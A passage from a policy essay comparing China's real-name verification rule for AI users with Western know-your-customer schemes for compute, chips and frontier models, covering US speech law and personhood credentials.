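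Users may also censor their own questions. The Constitutional Court of Korea thought that people who are unsure what the law prohibits would rather stay silent than risk punishment under their own names. Chinese law is vague enough to cause such doubt. Human Rights Watch criticises the draft cybercrime law for offences as vague as "disrupting online order", and warns that it would require service providers to monitor users constantly and report AI-generated "rumours". It cites a 2018 report in which David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, opposed laws that make companies monitor content proactively.

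The number of users grew by about 100 million in the first half of 2026, so defenders of the rule can argue that verification has not stopped people from using AI. But this growth shows only that people still find chatbots useful, not which questions they decided not to ask. Defenders can also point out that users keep their nicknames, though a nickname does not protect a political critic from the government.

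Stored identities can also leak. In July 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million people from the South Korean sites Nate and Cyworld, including names, passwords and national registration numbers, according to AP's *SKorea* (2011). That was equal to about 70% of the country's population. Inside Privacy wrote at the time that the real-name law had made the breach worse. A Chinese AI provider that holds only phone numbers has less data to leak, but a leak that linked phone numbers to chat histories could hurt people in ways that the Korean breach did not.

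The national service protects better against leaks, because platforms cannot leak documents they never received. But it also creates a central store of identities that would be valuable to any attacker. It may also make it harder for victims to sue. Hu pointed out that if neither the platform nor the carrier can identify the person behind an account, a victim will have to ask the state service, and there was no settled procedure for that when he spoke.

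The most serious objection is that the state can use the same link against its critics. When the government proposed the national service in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote on Weibo that its real purpose was "to step up the control of individual expressions online". Bloomberg's *China’s Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach* (2024) reported that the post had since disappeared. Du Zhaoyong, a lawyer, predicted a "destructive" effect on the flow of information.

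Hu replied that the service has nothing to do with policing speech. He compared it to a border post, which records that a traveller entered the country but not what the traveller did there. The comparison is fair for the service's own records, but the AI provider records what the user did, and the police can ask for those records. Daum was more candid in Bloomberg, saying that Chinese privacy rules usually protect people from companies and from each other, and that under the new system the government "of course still has access".

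Critics have reason to worry about how the authorities would use that access. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, told The China Project that the authorities also use Hong's charge against people who publish true news or criticise leaders. The draft cybercrime law would also let the police blacklist offenders from basic services such as getting a SIM card, and Human Rights Watch found no clear way to get off the list. Since most people verify themselves by phone, someone who could not get a number might also lose access to chatbots.

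Zhu Feida, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, defends identity checks as a way to trace fake news, provided that governments clearly define their own powers and prevent misuse, according to the university. China's rules do not yet meet that condition, because the articles requiring AI providers to help the police do not mention a court order.

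## How Western know-your-customer proposals for AI differ

Western proposals to identify AI users mostly borrow from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a firm to identify its customers and assess their risk before serving them. Egan and Heim explained in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that a US bank must check each customer's identity, judge how risky the customer is, and look harder at the risky ones. It must also find out who owns or controls a business customer, monitor accounts over time, and report suspicious activity to the government. The US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, enforces these duties. In November 2026 it proposed changing how often banks collect details about a business's owners, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

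Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions matches only the first of these steps. It requires providers to verify a user's identity, but not to assess how dangerous the user might be, so a fraudster with a working phone number can pass.

Banking also shows how people respond to such rules. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then became more evasive, and some split their money into smaller amounts, called structuring, to avoid the reports banks had to file on transactions above $10,000 in a day.

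### Buyers of computing power

Egan and Heim wanted to apply know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out chips for training AI models. The rules would cover only customers who buy about as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of customers bought that much in 2023.

Each business customer would give the cloud company proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a general statement of what the computing was for. The people who own or control the business would supply their names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. The cloud company would track usage through the chip hours it counts for billing, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the verification threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached the threshold unverified. It would not need to read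 anyone's code or data, but it would have to report high-risk customers to the government, such as firms on a US trade blacklist or with unexplained funding.

Egan and Heim acknowledged that a cloud company can't easily confirm what a customer is doing. A developer could also hide behind a shell company or split a project among several clouds, which is known as structuring. The scheme covers training models, not using finished ones, so someone who makes a face-swap video for a fraud would fall far below the threshold.

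On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader check. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used the service for large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), traces the identity checks to an executive order of 19 January 2021 against foreign hackers. The checks would apply to accounts of any size. Americans would be exempt, although cloud companies would have to ask every customer for some information to determine who is foreign.

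Commerce has apparently never made the rule final, so the whole text is still a proposal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks are based on the 2021 order, which he signed himself.

The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy.

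Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

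The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including direct and indirect ownership, according to the text quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). This check focuses on a company's owners and headquarters much more than on which employee logs in or what that person types.

An earlier chip rule came closer to checking users. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department set conditions for selling certain chips to China. One required the Chinese buyer to use "rigorous" KYC to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the buyer planned to rent out the computing power, the exporter also had to identify some of the intended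 remote users. A Chinese data centre could thus have to screen its customers under US rules while an AI app running on its machines verified users under Chinese rules.

### Users of powerful models

Microsoft's 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, one of the proposals that Egan and Heim built on, extended the idea from the cloud to the model. Microsoft suggested that developers of powerful AI should know the cloud their models run on, the customers who use them and the content they produce, and that labels should tell the public what AI had made. Together, the customer and content parts are much like China's combination of verification and labelling. But Microsoft meant its customer check for the most capable models, whereas Article 9 also covers a simple face-swap app.

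AI companies have since introduced checks of their own. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations might need to submit a government-issued ID to use some of its upcoming models, as Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. According to OpenAI's current help page, *API Organization Verification*, the company may now ask for verification before someone uses certain products, features, models or programmes. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and official documents. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. People who fail verification keep the access they already had. OpenAI does not say on that page who stores the documents.

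Anthropic's check works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may face the check when trying to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety measures. The user shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside verification company, collects and holds the images, but Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic discloses them to the authorities when "valid legal processes" require it. Anthropic had not said what share of users would face the check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

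A company may also ask customers how they plan to use its most sensitive models. OpenAI offers its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. This is closer to a bank's customer checks than phone verification is, because the company considers the customer's purpose as well as their name.

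The US government has also intervened directly, ordering Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign. Its photo ID checks might not have helped, since it accepts driving licences, which often don't show citizenship. The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

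Two weeks after that order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to a "small group of trusted partners" whom the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but did not want it to become the norm.

Age checks differ from identity checks, although both can use the same documents. A service that wants to keep children out only needs to know whether a user is above a certain age. It can estimate this from the user's face or confirm it through a third party without learning the user's name, but if it asks for a passport, it learns the name too. Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed a state age-verification bill in April 2026 because of the privacy risks of collecting IDs and biometric data, ID Tech Wire reported.

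### The schemes side by side

| | Chinese rule | US cloud proposals (2023 and 2024) | US chip rule (November 2026) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it identifies | Every user of a public service | Very large buyers and their owners (Egan and Heim); all foreign customers (Commerce) | Companies with a headquarters or parent in China or other listed places | Selected users and organisations |
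| Trigger | Using the service | Reaching a computing threshold, or being a foreign customer | Supplying chips to a data centre that serves such companies above a threshold | Requesting certain models or features, or a safety check |
| Harm aimed at | Fraud, defamation, illegal information | Dangerous new models; foreign hacking | Training of advanced AI by companies from rival states | Misuse of the company's models |
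| Who holds the data | The provider and the phone carrier, or the state identity service | The cloud company | Data centres and exporters | Persona, for Anthropic; OpenAI does not specify |
| How the state obtains it | Providers must assist inspectors and police | Cloud companies report certain customers or training runs | Through licence applications and investigations | Through legal process, such as a subpoena |
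| What a court can review | The disclosure articles mention no court order | The rule itself, if Commerce adopts it | Very little beyond constitutional claims | A demand for data, if someone challenges it |

The United States' advantage in the last row is less clear than it may seem. American investigators can often get a customer's name with a subpoena that no judge has approved, although the company can challenge it in court. Judges have even less say over export controls, because the 2018 law behind the chip rule exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies.

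### Is KYC the Chinese rule under another name?

A Chinese user who signs up with a phone number gives the AI provider much less personal information than an American who shows Anthropic a passport and a selfie. Egan and Heim's scheme would send some customers' details to the US government without waiting for a request. The events of June 2026 showed that Washington can decide who may use a model and give little explanation. Anthropic said the letter it received gave no details of the security concern.

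Most people who ask an American chatbot about a rash or a debt never have to show an ID, and the companies' checks are not designed to link such questions to a legal name. Article 9, on its better reading, requires that link for everyone from the start. It also targets ordinary speech offences such as rumours and defamation, whereas most of the Western schemes target hacking, weapons or military competition. A political critic therefore has much more to fear from the Chinese rule than from a Western identity-check threshold set at the cost of training GPT-4.

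The Chinese requirement and the Western proposals also have things in common. Both make private companies check identities, on the state's behalf or with the state in mind, and people evade both by borrowing someone else's identity, whether a villager's or a shell company's. Neither can do much about a person who runs an open-weight model at home. American users may also have to identify themselves nearly as often as Chinese users do if companies extend their checks from a few advanced models to all of them, or if the US government again bars foreigners from a popular model.

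American law would make it hard for the government to require this openly. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Ohio had argued that names on leaflets helped it prevent fraud and libel, which is close to the CAC's argument for Article 9. The majority reasoned that Ohio could punish false statements directly and had no good reason to identify every leaflet writer, honest or not.

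A US version of Article 9 would face the same objection, since it would identify everyone who used AI to write a leaflet. The government could reply that McIntyre had to reveal her name to readers, while a verified user can keep a nickname. A 2002 ruling weakens that reply. The court struck down a village's rule that people register with the mayor's office before going door to door for a cause, partly because it took away their anonymity.

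The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from choosing to ask users for a passport. In 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, which suggests that it will accept some identity checks with a narrow purpose. The court has not decided whether typing a request into a chatbot counts as protected speech.

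### Proving that a user is a person

Some misuse depends on one operator posing as thousands of people, and stopping that does not require anyone's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else.

A government or private issuer would first check that someone is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The person would then keep the credential on their phone. When a website requested proof, the phone would send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof would show that the visitor holds a valid credential, but not which one. The website would also receive a code unique to that person and that site, so it could limit each person to one account. Even the issuer could not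 use these codes to track the person across sites.

Personhood credentials would make bulk registration much more expensive. A paid posting group that runs 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 willing people or stolen credentials. But the credentials would do little to stop one person from cloning a voice and calling one victim, because the caller would qualify for a credential and the police could not use it to find them. Article 9, by contrast, is generally better at helping police trace a single caller than at preventing bulk registration. The gangs that buy villagers' identities could also buy personhood credentials, and would have less reason to worry about being traced.

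Parts of the idea already exist. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to issue a proof of personhood called World ID. World started before Adler and colleagues published their proposal, and it reached the United States in 2025. That year Google released free software that lets people prove their age with a zero-knowledge proof. European Union countries have until the end of 2026 to offer digital identity wallets, which let users share a single fact, such as being over 18. Cryptographers have warned that the wallets' design could still let others link a person's separate uses of a wallet.

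China's national online identity service looks similar to personhood credentials from a website's perspective, but the state can still trace the service's users. Personhood credentials would prevent anyone, including the police, from tracing users.
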